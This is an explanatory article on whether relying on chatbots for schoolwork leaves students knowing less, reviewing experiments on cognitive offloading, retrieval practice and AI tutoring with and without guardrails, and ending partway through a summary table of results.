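# Dependence on chatbots in education and the loss of grounded knowledge

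## What is feared about learning from chatbots?

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a program that answers questions and does tasks in ordinary dialogue. It runs on a large language model, which has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. The best known, ChatGPT, came out in late 2022. By early 2026, 54% of American teenagers were using AI for schoolwork, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in Fortune (2026). By then, teachers, parents and researchers were arguing about how this affects learning. The fear is that students who lean on chatbots finish their assignments but end up knowing less, reason less for themselves and stop checking whether answers are true.

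A course at New York University's Stern School of Business shows where the worry comes from. Students there handed in clearly argued analyses of their projects, with sensible trade-offs and proper citations. When the instructors questioned them in class, many could not explain a single decision from their own work. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) judged the gap too consistent to be explained by nerves. Their field report covers two classes of 36 and 37 students, so it gives little idea of how common the problem is, but instructors elsewhere report it too. Gecker (2026) writes in *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* that Chris Schaffer, a biomedical engineer at Cornell, still sets written problems but no longer grades them. Instead, he grades a 20-minute conversation in which the student has to defend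 the answers.

### Why good work is not evidence of learning

Teachers used to read a good essay as a sign that its writer had understood something. The inference was never safe, since a parent might have helped, but it mostly held because before chatbots it was hard to produce the essay without doing the thinking. A correct solution now shows that a student and a chatbot can together solve the problem, but the student could have done nearly all of the work or none of it. Teachers can't tell which by reading. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite an experiment in which untrained readers did no better than chance at spotting text by GPT-3, a model from 2020, and brief training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. To find out what the student knows, somebody has to look at unaided performance, meaning how well the student does without the chatbot.

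In 2026, after a shooting on campus, the Brown University economist Roberto Serrano gave his class a take-home, closed-book midterm instead of an in-person one. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the 86 students averaged 96 out of 100, although the exam was harder than usual and the course average had previously been between 65 and 80. Dozens of students used the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT produced when the graders tested it. Serrano held the final in person, and the average was 48.

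The 48-point drop does not measure the damage the chatbot did. The midterm and the final were different exams, and only 59 students sat the final. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* counts 18 who had dropped the course and nine who did not turn up. Nobody knows how these students would have done if chatbots did not exist. If Serrano is right about the cheating, though, the episode shows that the class average of 96 did not measure what the class knew.

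Cheating is a side issue, because a student who uses a chatbot with the teacher's permission may learn just as little as one who breaks the rules. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think it is misleading to call the problem cheating.

### Three claims that need separate tests

The fear bundles together claims that could turn out differently:

- Students learn less of the subject. An exam on the material, without the chatbot, tests this directly.
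- Students lose the habits of independent reasoning, such as planning an approach, staying with a hard problem or noticing that an argument has gone wrong. An exam on familiar material could miss this entirely. Researchers have to set unfamiliar problems, or watch how students work.
- Students stop checking answers against reality. Here the obvious test is to slip false answers in among true ones and count how many students catch them.

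Learning less from chatbot-assisted homework and believing whatever a chatbot says are separate problems. A student could do well in every exam and still believe what a chatbot tells her about vaccines, or learn less algebra and still be a careful thinker. The problems are connected, though, because students need some knowledge of a subject to check an answer. *AI's future for students is in our hands*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says that young learners who lack the foundations of a subject are especially likely to take a chatbot's misinformation as fact.

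### What the words mean

"Dependence" can mean a habit (the student opens the chatbot before reading the question), a loss of ability (she cannot do the task without it) or distress (she panics when it is unavailable). These do not always occur together. Many accountants reach for a calculator out of habit and can still do long division, and a student can be miserable about a chatbot-free exam and then pass it comfortably. Dependence here means reliance on a tool that leaves a person less able, or less willing, to do the task without it. Habit alone does not meet that definition, and distress matters mainly when it discourages the student from trying.

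Overreliance, unlike dependence, means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong or should have been checked. A student who copies a wrong date she could quickly have looked up is overrelying, though she may not be dependent on the chatbot. A student who can no longer draft an essay alone but verifies every sentence the chatbot gives her is dependent but not overrelying. Fluent prose makes overreliance easy. In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 empirical studies, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) warn that students mistake well-written answers for reliable ones.

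"Grounded knowledge" has no settled technical meaning, and philosophers, psychologists and AI engineers use "grounding" in different ways. Here it means knowledge that a person can support from their own reasoning, observation or checked sources, and can use without the chatbot. Sources are included because people can't work out facts such as the date of the French Revolution for themselves. A student who memorises a chatbot's correct answer, but can support it only by saying that the chatbot gave it, has a true belief without grounded knowledge. The student could get the missing support by reality-checking, which means testing a claim against evidence, other sources or one's own knowledge before accepting it.

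### How researchers test such claims

Students who choose to use chatbots differ from those who do not. They may be weaker, busier or keener on technology, and any of these could affect their marks. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by taking the choice away. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns half of 200 pupils to practise fractions with a chatbot and the other half to practise without one. A week later, all of them sit the same test without a chatbot. The chatbot group averages 62 and the other group 66. Because the assignment did not depend on ability or diligence, the groups differed at the start only by chance, so the 4-point gap is due to either the chatbot or chance.

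Judging how large the gap is, and how plausible luck is as an explanation, requires the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the average is 64 and the SD is 10, about two-thirds of pupils will usually score between 54 and 74, and a gap of four points is 0.4 SD. On another test with an SD of 100, a gap of 40 points would be the same size, which is why researchers use the SD to compare results across tests. A pupil in the exact middle of the class who fell by 0.4 SD would drop behind about 16 of every 100 classmates. With 100 pupils in each group, the averages would typically differ by about 1.4 points through chance alone, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of four. With ten pupils in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of about 4.5 points, so a four-point gap would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

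Researchers often can't choose at random who uses chatbots. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so they have to rely on existing records. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change in a group not exposed. If pupils at School A start using chatbots, their average score might fall from 70 to 65, while at School B, where nobody uses them, it falls from 60 to 58. Someone who compared only the final scores would think chatbots helped, since 65 is higher than 58. Someone who looked only at School A would attribute all 5 points of its fall to chatbots. But School B's average fell by 2 points without any chatbots, perhaps because the exam was harder that year, so the estimated effect is a fall of 3 points. This method works only if the two schools' averages would otherwise have changed by the same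 amount. If School A also lost its best maths teacher that year, the 3 points may have nothing to do with chatbots.

### Who makes the case, and how strongly

Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world* (January 2026) concludes that, for now, the risks of generative AI in children's education "overshadow its benefits". It draws on consultations with more than 500 students, teachers, parents and others across 50 countries, a review of over 400 studies, and a Delphi panel, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and revise their views. One teacher in the study, quoted in Fortune (2026), said, "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems."

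Their argument centres on a loop. A student hands some thinking to the chatbot, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, and gets a better grade for less time and effort. The reward encourages more offloading, and the student's own abilities decline. Rebecca Winthrop, who co-wrote the report, now thinks "decline" is the wrong word. In Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), she argues that people have offloaded mental work at least since the invention of writing, but adults mostly offload skills they already have, whereas a child who offloads may never build the skill. She proposes "cognitive stunting", by analogy with children who grow too little because they lack food. If she is right, the harm will be hard to detect. A stunted child's scores could still rise every year, but by less than they otherwise would have, and only a comparison with similar children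 would reveal the difference.

Interviews can show what teachers are noticing, but they are poor evidence of what caused it. Where the report sets out the loop, it presents it as the view of the people interviewed. The report also describes the project as a "premortem", an exercise in imagining how things could go wrong while there is still time to prevent it, which is sensible but will naturally turn up risks. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, complains that the report "does not systematically weigh evidence". The verdict is best read as a considered judgement about where things are heading.

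The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, takes a more conditional view. Its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) argues that general-purpose chatbots can improve students' work without improving what they know, and that tools with a clear teaching purpose show more promise. Its main evidence is a randomised experiment in Türkiye with about 1,000 high-school students, who practised maths with a plain chatbot, with a version set up to avoid giving direct answers, or with only their notes and textbook. The plain-chatbot group did 48% better than the textbook group in practice and 17% worse in a closed-book exam. Students with the tutoring version did 127% better in practice but about the same in the exam, which illustrates the OECD's point that better performance does not always mean more learning. The Outlook's opening editorial reads as though the 17% fall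 applied to both chatbot groups, but it applied only to the plain-chatbot group. The OECD acknowledges that much of the research is too small in scale to be conclusive.

*Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses the strongest language of all, including "cognitive atrophy". It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and adds no data, but it gives the most complete account of how the harms might connect. In its account, students with low self-efficacy (little belief that they can do a task themselves) use the chatbot to compensate. They then avoid the challenges that would have built their confidence, and so rely on it more. Once they see it as convenient and accurate, they stop questioning it, and over time they lose the ability to assess and verify its answers. Each link is plausible, but some of the support is only correlational.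 In one study, for example, people who relied more on AI scored lower on a test of critical thinking, but this may simply be because weaker critical thinkers are readier to use AI.

### The hope on the other side

Some people hope, however, that chatbots could give every student a patient tutor. A pupil who is stuck needs someone to work out why, and a teacher with thirty pupils cannot sit with each one. A chatbot is available at any hour and can explain the same step repeatedly, in different ways. Favero and colleagues accept that this could be especially valuable where teachers are scarce, and that instant feedback could help students set goals, track their progress and work more independently. On this view, a chatbot reduces dependence, because a student who can get unstuck at home no longer has to wait for the teacher. The Brookings researchers see particular benefits for pupils with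 disabilities and for those learning in more than one language.

The hope has experimental support too. The OECD describes a randomised trial in a Harvard physics course that compared a well-taught class with an AI tutor configured to use the same teaching methods. Students learned more from the tutor, by 0.63 standard deviations, and in less time. If scores follow a bell curve, the median student in the tutored group would have outscored about 74% of the classroom group.

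But the researchers had designed that tutor around a method of teaching, and most students use other tools. In the talk *Using Generative AI in Education*, the Outlook's editor, Vincent-Lancrin (2026), draws on surveys from several European countries and reports that school pupils left to themselves use chatbots more as an improved search engine than to work through problems. University students in Germany and Austria mostly use them to look things up, find ideas and translate, and less often to get feedback on their own learning.

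## How could asking a chatbot leave a student knowing less?

The proposed explanations concern what a student stops doing because a chatbot is there, such as trying to remember a method or deciding whether an essay is good enough. They rest on the OECD's point that a student can perform well without learning much. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* that the same is true of cramming. A student who crams the night before a test can do well and remember little of the material later.

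### Practice that never happens

Recalling something helps you learn it, as well as showing that you know it. Psychologists call learning this way retrieval practice. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about either the sun or sea otters. One group read it about 14 times over four five-minute periods. Another read it about three times in one period, then tried three times to write down everything they could remember on a blank sheet, without being told what they had missed.

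Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled 83% of the passage and the students who had practised recall remembered 71%. After a week, the rereaders recalled 40% and the recall group 61%. The recall group spent longer on the task in total, because each recall attempt lasted ten minutes. But in a companion experiment with equal times, students who had read once and recalled once remembered 56% after a week, while those who had read twice remembered 42%.

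A student who reads a chatbot's solution is at best in the same position as the rereaders. The study's figures won't carry over to solving equations, which is harder than remembering facts about sea otters. But the reversal matters for anyone testing chatbots, because a quiz at the end of the lesson could favour the students who will remember least a week later.

People tend to remember things better if they produced them themselves, which is called the generation effect. Someone who sees "hot – c___" and supplies "cold" is more likely to remember the pair than someone who reads "hot – cold". The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions like these, which make studying harder but improve later memory.

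Many difficulties are not desirable, though. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* (Fan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has to compare two competing explanations. The effort will probably teach her something if she has some criteria to judge them by, but without any she may simply guess, which the paper calls floundering. A chatbot that helps a floundering student make progress has not deprived her of useful practice.

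### Handing over the work

Students often have good reasons to skip the practice. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) count even setting a phone reminder or tilting your head to look at a rotated picture as offloading. In their model, people compare how well they expect to do alone with how well they expect to do with the tool, and choose accordingly. The result then shapes what they expect next time.

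People's beliefs about their own ability therefore matter as well as the ability itself. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, people saved the hardest items, and their confidence in their memory predicted whether they used the saved copies. Morrison and Richmond's *Offloading items from memory* describes earlier work in which people who rated their memory as poor offloaded more, even when those ratings did not match how good their memory actually was. So a student who wrongly thinks she is bad at maths may ask for help she doesn't need.

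Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, found that students memorised less when they could look information up instantly. They had 172 students copy arrangements of 12 everyday objects on a tablet, switching between the original and their copy because they could not see both at once. The original opened instantly for half of the students and after two seconds for the other half. Students with instant access looked at it more often (3.6 times per arrangement, against 2.3) and finished sooner. In a surprise memory test afterwards, they put 5.9 of the 12 objects in the right place, against 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

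In another of their experiments, some students had to look back at the original after every single object, so they had to remember almost nothing as they worked. On a later memory test, those who had not been warned about it placed 1.8 objects correctly, and those who had been warned placed 4.2. The second score was not far below those of students who could look whenever they liked, who placed 4.7 without a warning and 5.2 with one. Offloading did much less damage when people also meant to learn. This is more encouraging for students preparing for an exam than for those who just want to finish an assignment.

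Remembering the positions of pictures is very different from doing schoolwork. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, note that other researchers have not always been able to repeat the findings on memory and search engines, and they call worries about long-term harm "mainly speculative" for now. Chatbots also take over different work from search engines. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (2026) points out that a chatbot can do the reasoning and evaluating as well as the remembering.

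Offloading sometimes changes the task itself, which could change what a student learns. In an earlier experiment by Florean's group, people planned the shortest route between places on a map. Those with a pen marked the places and could then largely see a good route, while those without one had to remember the places and plan stretch by stretch. The two groups therefore practised different skills. Similarly, a student who reads finished proofs practises reading them, which is useful but won't necessarily teach her to write one.

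### Handing over the judgement

A student doing homework also has to decide which part to start with, whether she has understood the question and when the work is good enough. She can hand these decisions over to a chatbot too. Such judgements about one's own understanding, and about what to study, check or ask, make up metacognition.

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, asked 117 university students to write an essay in English, their second language, about education in 2035. The students had two hours to read and write, then an hour to revise. For the revision, the researchers randomly assigned each student ChatGPT, a live chat with an experienced writing teacher, a set of automatic writing checks or no help. They set up ChatGPT to give advice without writing the essay, though some students pasted its example sentences into their essays. The ChatGPT group's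 essays improved by about two points more than those of every other group. The groups did about equally well on tests of the subject matter and of a related topic.

The researchers also logged clicks and keystrokes. Students without help tended to move between their draft, the reading and the instructions. Students with ChatGPT kept returning to it to change and assess their drafts. Those with the human teacher moved more between reading the instructions and evaluating their own work, so getting help does not in itself stop people from judging for themselves. The researchers proposed the term "metacognitive laziness" for dependence on AI in which learners leave this kind of judgement to the AI and connect it less well to the task.

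The evidence for laziness is weaker than the name suggests, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established way of measuring it. The ChatGPT group returned to the instructions and marking criteria more often than the students without help, and planned and monitored their work about as often. The study also logged conversations with ChatGPT as "other", so if a student thought hard about a suggestion and rejected it, that thinking would not have been counted. Yan and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that frequent use fosters laziness, but it covered only one revision session. They cite it again when they warn about motivation, although it found no significant difference in motivation.

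Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, is sceptical of the experiment's design but finds the concept useful, which seems fair. He worries that the student becomes more passive in the whole process around the task, not just in the part she handed over. *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration* (2026) also gives a good reason to expect trouble. People monitor their thinking by noticing how the work is going. A student who needed three attempts at a step knows that she is weak there. If a chatbot did the step, she misses that sign, and its fluent answer may make her overconfident about what she knows.

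### One problem, three ways of asking

Suppose a student has this homework problem. A bag holds five red balls and three blue ones, and you take out two without putting the first one back. What is the chance that at least one is blue?

The quick method is to find the chance that neither ball is blue and subtract it from 1. The first ball is red with probability 5/8. That leaves four red balls among seven, so the second is red with probability 4/7. Multiplying the two gives 20/56, so the answer is 36/56, or about 64%. A common slip is to forget that the first ball is gone and use 5/8 twice, which gives about 61%. Because 61% looks just as reasonable as 64%, the student can catch the slip only by going back over the reasoning.

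A student who has to find the chance of drawing at least one blue ball from a bag could paste the question into a chatbot and copy out the answer. This is homework outsourcing, and she misses the practice the assignment was meant to give. Or she could start by listing all the ways of drawing a blue ball, lose track and ask for a hint. The chatbot suggests working out the chance of drawing no blue balls, and she does the rest. Or she could work out the whole problem, get 61% and ask the chatbot to criticise her reasoning without giving the answer. It points out that the first draw changes what is left in the bag for the second.

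| Mental step | Asks for the answer | Tries, then asks for a hint | Solves it, then asks for criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what "at least one" requires | Chatbot | Student | Student |
| Finding a method | Chatbot | Student tries, chatbot helps | Student |
| Seeing that the first draw affects the second | Chatbot | Student | Student misses it, chatbot points it out |
| Doing the arithmetic | Chatbot | Student | Student |
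| Checking the reasoning | Nobody, unless she chooses to | Student | Student if she checks before asking, otherwise chatbot |
| Judging whether she could do another one alone | Student, with little to go on | Student, knowing where she got stuck | Student, knowing what she got wrong |

*Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI* (Singh, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a beginner writing a program. A beginner who searches the web has to understand several sources, apply them to the problem and compare the results. A beginner who asks a chatbot can skip much of the remembering, applying and analysing. This is only an illustration, and it does not show how many students work in each way.

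A student can still learn something by asking a chatbot for the answer. Textbooks print worked solutions because beginners can learn from them, and a student who covers up the chatbot's solution and tries the problem again the next day still gets retrieval practice. Asking for hints instead doesn't always prevent the chatbot from giving too much help, since five hints in a row may add up to the full answer.

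A student who asks a chatbot to criticize every answer as soon as she has written it gets no practice at checking her own work, though she still practices solving problems. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) treats asking a chatbot to find weaknesses in a solution as a use that can leave the student in control. That is plausible if she has already looked for weaknesses herself.

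### When handing work over helps

Working memory can handle only a few new things at once. The psychologist John Sweller based cognitive load theory on this limit. *The extended hollowed mind* (Klein and Klein, 2025) describes the theory's three kinds of load: the difficulty of the topic itself, the effort added by a confusing presentation, and the effort of building lasting knowledge. Offloading should help when it removes effort that teaches nothing relevant, if the student then gives the topic the attention she has saved.

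In the ball problem, a student who is still learning English might ask what "without replacement" means. The answer lets her start on the problem without losing any practice in probability. She could also let the chatbot multiply the fractions, if she is already good at that. In a lesson on fractions, though, the chatbot would be doing the work she is meant to practice. Teachers therefore need to know what an exercise is for before they can judge whether a request is good or bad. Some tasks are not meant for learning, and Fan, Yan and colleagues accept that offloading a routine, low-stakes job can be a sensible use of effort.

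The proviso about saved attention matters because students may not put that attention to use. In the copying experiments, students who could choose how often to look did not seem to use the effort they saved to remember more. Yan and colleagues describe a study in which students who researched a scientific controversy with ChatGPT found the work less demanding than students who used a search engine did, but reasoned less well about the controversy. Apparently they didn't use the spare capacity to think harder.

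### How small gaps could grow

Having a chatbot solve one problem hardly matters. The more worrying accounts describe harm that builds over months, because later topics in school depend on earlier ones. In a probability problem, a student who is fluent with fractions can treat 5/8 × 4/7 as a single step and concentrate on why the second fraction is different. Without that fluency, the student has to think about the arithmetic and the probability at once, and may run out of attention before getting to the probability. The next term's topic then assumes that the student understands both.

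Klein and Klein argue that students who engage little with a topic don't build the knowledge they would need to judge a chatbot's next answer about it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this cumulative loss mathematically, with three assumptions: people need some existing ability in order to learn, they need practice, and they forget what they don't use. From these it derives a critical threshold and a loss of skill that can become irreversible. One of its examples of disuse is a study of doctors who, after 12 weeks of using AI, detected precancerous growths in the bowel 21% less often when working without it. Those doctors already had the skill, so the assumption that learning needs existing ability is more relevant to the stunting that Winthrop describes.

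Losing skill might also make a student ask more. The Brookings researchers and Favero and colleagues both describe such a loop, and psychologists have tested parts of it. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* (2016) describes an experiment by the psychologist Benjamin Storm. Some people answered hard trivia questions from memory and others looked the answers up. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to search. Those who had searched before were more likely to search again, even when they had to get off a sofa and use an old, slow iPod. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* reports that 30% of those who had searched earlier did not try to answer a single easy question from memory.

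Storm's participants can't have lost much memory during one experiment, so the effect he found is habit. For the full loop to occur, people must also offload more when their skill is weaker, which Morrison and Richmond's summary supports, and their skill must weaken when they stop practicing. There is some evidence for each link, but these studies don't follow the same students through the whole loop.

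*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a feedback loop in which people's reliance on AI depends on how well it has recently served them, and their skill depends on how much they practise. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a student asks the chatbot whenever she expects to score below 60 on her own. Her skill rises by two points each week she works alone and falls by one each week she asks. Two students who start at 61 and 59 are at 81 and 49 after ten weeks. The gap between them has grown from two points to 32, although both followed the same rule and neither made a foolish choice in any week.

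The student whose skill has fallen to 49 would have to work alone for six weeks before it passed 60 again, and she would hand in worse homework the whole time. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) concludes from a related model that a population's return from reliance on AI depends on how quickly people relearn skills, not on how quickly they lose them. In the toy version, the student would need only two weeks if practice raised her skill by six points a week.

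Models like these show that the loop is coherent, but not that it exists, because the outcome depends on the assumptions. Real students don't switch at exactly 60, and they have teachers and parents who may notice a slide to 49 and step in.

### What each mechanism predicts

A low mark in a chatbot-free exam fits several of these accounts. The 17% fall in the Turkish school experiment, for example, could have come from missed practice or from students misjudging when they had studied enough. More detailed predictions are needed to tell the mechanisms apart:

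- If lost practice is to blame, students should do worse on the particular steps that the chatbot did for them and about as well as before on the rest. The gap should be wider a week later than at the end of the lesson.
- If the trouble is offloading without any intention to learn, students who know that an unaided exam is coming should lose much less than students who don't. Making the chatbot slightly slower or more awkward to use should also help.
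- Delegated metacognition should show up in choices. Students would pick the wrong topics to revise, stop too early and predict their own marks badly. This could happen even to students who had solved many of the problems themselves.
- Cumulative loss should be almost invisible in a one-hour experiment and grow over a school year. It should be worse in mathematics, where each topic needs the last, than in subjects whose topics stand more on their own.
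- The loop predicts that students whom researchers assign to use a chatbot will later choose it more often, including for problems they could have solved alone. Students who began the year close together should drift apart, with the heaviest users falling behind. If use rises and the gap stays the same, the loop is either weak or something is interrupting it.

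## Do students learn less in experiments when a chatbot helps them?

Students sometimes learn less when a chatbot helps them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's work while they have it, but leaves their ability to work alone unchanged or worse. This summary fits several of the best-known results. But in one 2026 experiment, students with an ordinary chatbot learned more than students without one, and they still knew more a week later. Before averaging the results, it helps to look at what the chatbot did in each experiment.

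### Maths practice in Türkiye

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes the Turkish school experiment that the OECD relies on. The researchers ran it in autumn 2023 in about fifty classes at one large high school. The school had already sorted students into ordinary classes at random. The researchers then randomly assigned each class to use a plain chatbot, a version with guardrails (limits built in for learners) or no chatbot.

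Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's maths. In each, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam with no books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Practice and exam marks both counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to take the exam seriously but also to get the practice answers from wherever they could.

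The percentages are large partly because the marks were low. The textbook group averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. The plain chatbot raised practice marks by about 14 points (the 48% gain) and lowered exam marks by about 5 points (the 17% loss), or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The chatbot with guardrails raised practice marks by 36 points, and its users' exam marks were within half a point of the textbook group's. Given the margin of error, it could have lowered their exam marks by about three points or raised them by about two.

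Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked the same to students, but they had different hidden instructions, which the researchers printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The plain chatbot's instructions were to help with the problem and follow the student's wishes carefully, so a student who asked for the answer usually got one. The other chatbot's instructions were to ask for the student's own work first, start with as small a hint as possible, and never give the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct answer to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. For example, when one problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the instructions explained how to help students who took the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3, a common mistake.

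The guardrails therefore stopped the chatbot both from giving away answers and from getting them wrong. The second change mattered because GPT-4 was poor at these problems. When the researchers asked the plain version for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time.

The plain chatbot's wrong answers do not seem to explain the damage better than missed practice does. In practice, students did worse on the problems the chatbot tended to get wrong, as they would if they were copying. If its faulty reasoning had also misled them, they should have done especially badly on the matching exam problems, but Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that they did. Students also did not seem to be following the working. Their most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?" If they had been following it, they should have caught slips in arithmetic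 more easily than mistakes in method, but both kinds of error lowered practice marks by about the same amount.

Chatbots have become far better at school maths since 2023, so copied practice work would now earn higher marks. But if copying caused the harm, correct answers won't remove it and may make copying more tempting, so the result is still relevant.

Students who used the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those whose chatbot had guardrails wrongly thought it had improved their exam results. This is roughly what one would expect if students had relied on the chatbot to judge their understanding, though students misjudge their learning in other settings too.

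The experiment covers one subject at one school, and students took the exam at the end of the same lesson, so the size of the gap a month later is unknown. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, also warns against concluding that a well-designed chatbot can't improve learning: "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

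### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report the opposite result for 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective American college. In spring 2025, each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About half of the students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI, while the rest could use the web but no AI. Without any help, everyone then took a five-question test and, about a week later, a ten-question test and wrote a second essay.

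On the first test, students without AI got 56% of the questions right, and those allowed to use it got about 7 percentage points more. A week later the gap was about 5 points. These gaps amount to one extra correct answer for every three students on the first test and one for every two on the second. Both equal 0.27 SD, because scores on the second test, which was longer, were less spread out. That is a large effect for education research, where Contractor and Reyes cite a median of 0.10 SD across 747 trials of educational programmes. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or as high as half an SD.

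Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking could account for up to a third of the AI group's immediate gain, since about 17% of that group broke the rules during the first test, compared with 5% of the other students. The test a week later is therefore better evidence of learning.

In the first session, the essays of students who could use AI were not clearly better than the others'. A week later, when nobody had AI, those same students wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question than the others did. Graders also rated the overall quality of their essays higher, but chance could explain the difference.

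Contractor and Reyes think these students gained partly because of how they spent their time. Both groups used nearly all of the 35 minutes, but students with AI spent less of it on drafting and other writing, and more on reading and searching. They also enjoyed the work more. They had a reason to learn, because they knew that a test was coming and that each correct answer earned a ticket in a cash lottery. In the copying experiments by Grinschgl's group, offloading harmed memory much less when people also meant to remember.

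About two-thirds of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. An AI classifier sorted their conversations by whether the chatbot had worked with the student or done the work for them. About half of the users worked with the chatbot, mostly asking for explanations, and a week later they scored 0.29 SD higher than the control group on the test. About a third had the chatbot do the work, mostly asking for text. Their first essays were much better than the control group's, but their second essays were no better, and their test scores were 0.19 SD higher, a difference not distinguishable from zero. Contractor and Reyes see this as evidence that the way students use AI determines what they retain. The essay results support this, but the test results hardly do, since 0.29 and 0.19 are too close to tell apart with a few dozen students in each group. The students also chose how to use the chatbot,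 and those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic.

Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that spreading AI through colleges will raise learning. Their students worked in a supervised room with little else to do, whereas students at home can let the chatbot write the essay and stop working. If a chatbot makes each minute of study 20% more productive but a student studies for half as long, she learns 40% less than she would have without it.

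### New software and reference lists

Adults learning for work are in a similar position to students, and one experiment found that they learned much less with AI help. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program handle several jobs at once. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a summary of the trial, although the result does not reflect well on its product. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, knew Python but not Trio. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution.

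On a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, which is finding out why a program fails. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. The time saved was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic describes the difference in quiz scores as 17%, the same figure as in Türkiye, but the programmers' scores differed by 17 points out of 100 and the scores in Türkiye by 5. Measured in standard deviations, the programmers' loss was about 0.74, nearly four times the loss in Türkiye. With so few people in the study, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3.

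The programmers without AI ran into more errors, including some involving the ideas that the quiz covered. Anthropic's researchers suspect that fixing those errors taught the programmers to debug. That would make the errors a desirable difficulty in Bjork's sense, and it fits the prediction that people lose most on the steps that the AI took over.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people worked and identified six patterns. Four people handed all the coding to the assistant. They were the fastest, at about 19 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to find and fix their bugs. They took 31 minutes and had the lowest average, 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged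 86%, but two people are too few to prove anything, and as at Middlebury, nobody had assigned them to work that way.

*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports two trials with a longer delay, both at Komazawa University in Tokyo. Some students could use Google's chatbot (first called Bard, later Gemini) while learning a skill and others could not, and all took a test without it 14 days later. In the first trial, 50 students worked on essay writing. The chatbot group scored 6.50 on the test and the others 6.23, so there was no sign of harm. In the second, 65 different students learned to create references, a task with strict rules. The chatbot group scored 5.98 and the others 7.54, a difference of 1.3 standard deviations and the largest loss in any of these experiments.

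The researchers suggest that strict rules made the reference task tedious, so students left it to the chatbot. Another explanation is that undergraduates have written essays for years, so one more session changes little with or without help, but most know few of the rules for references until they have to apply them. Both explanations were proposed after the results were known, and the two trials took place seven months apart with different students. The essay data are also compatible with a loss of 1.1 points, or nearly half an SD, so a loss as large as the Turkish one could easily have gone undetected.

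### Why the results differ

Side by side, the results look like this, with a minus sign where the group with AI did worse without it:

| Experiment | Learners | Work done with AI | Unaided test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | School students | Maths practice | Similar problems, same lesson | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, with guardrails | School students | Maths practice | Similar problems, same lesson | About 0 |
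| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Learning a topic and writing an essay | Multiple choice, at once and a week later | +0.27 SD both times |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Coding with new software | Quiz, same session | −0.74 SD |
| *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, essays | 50 undergraduates | Essay writing | Essay, 14 days later | About 0 |
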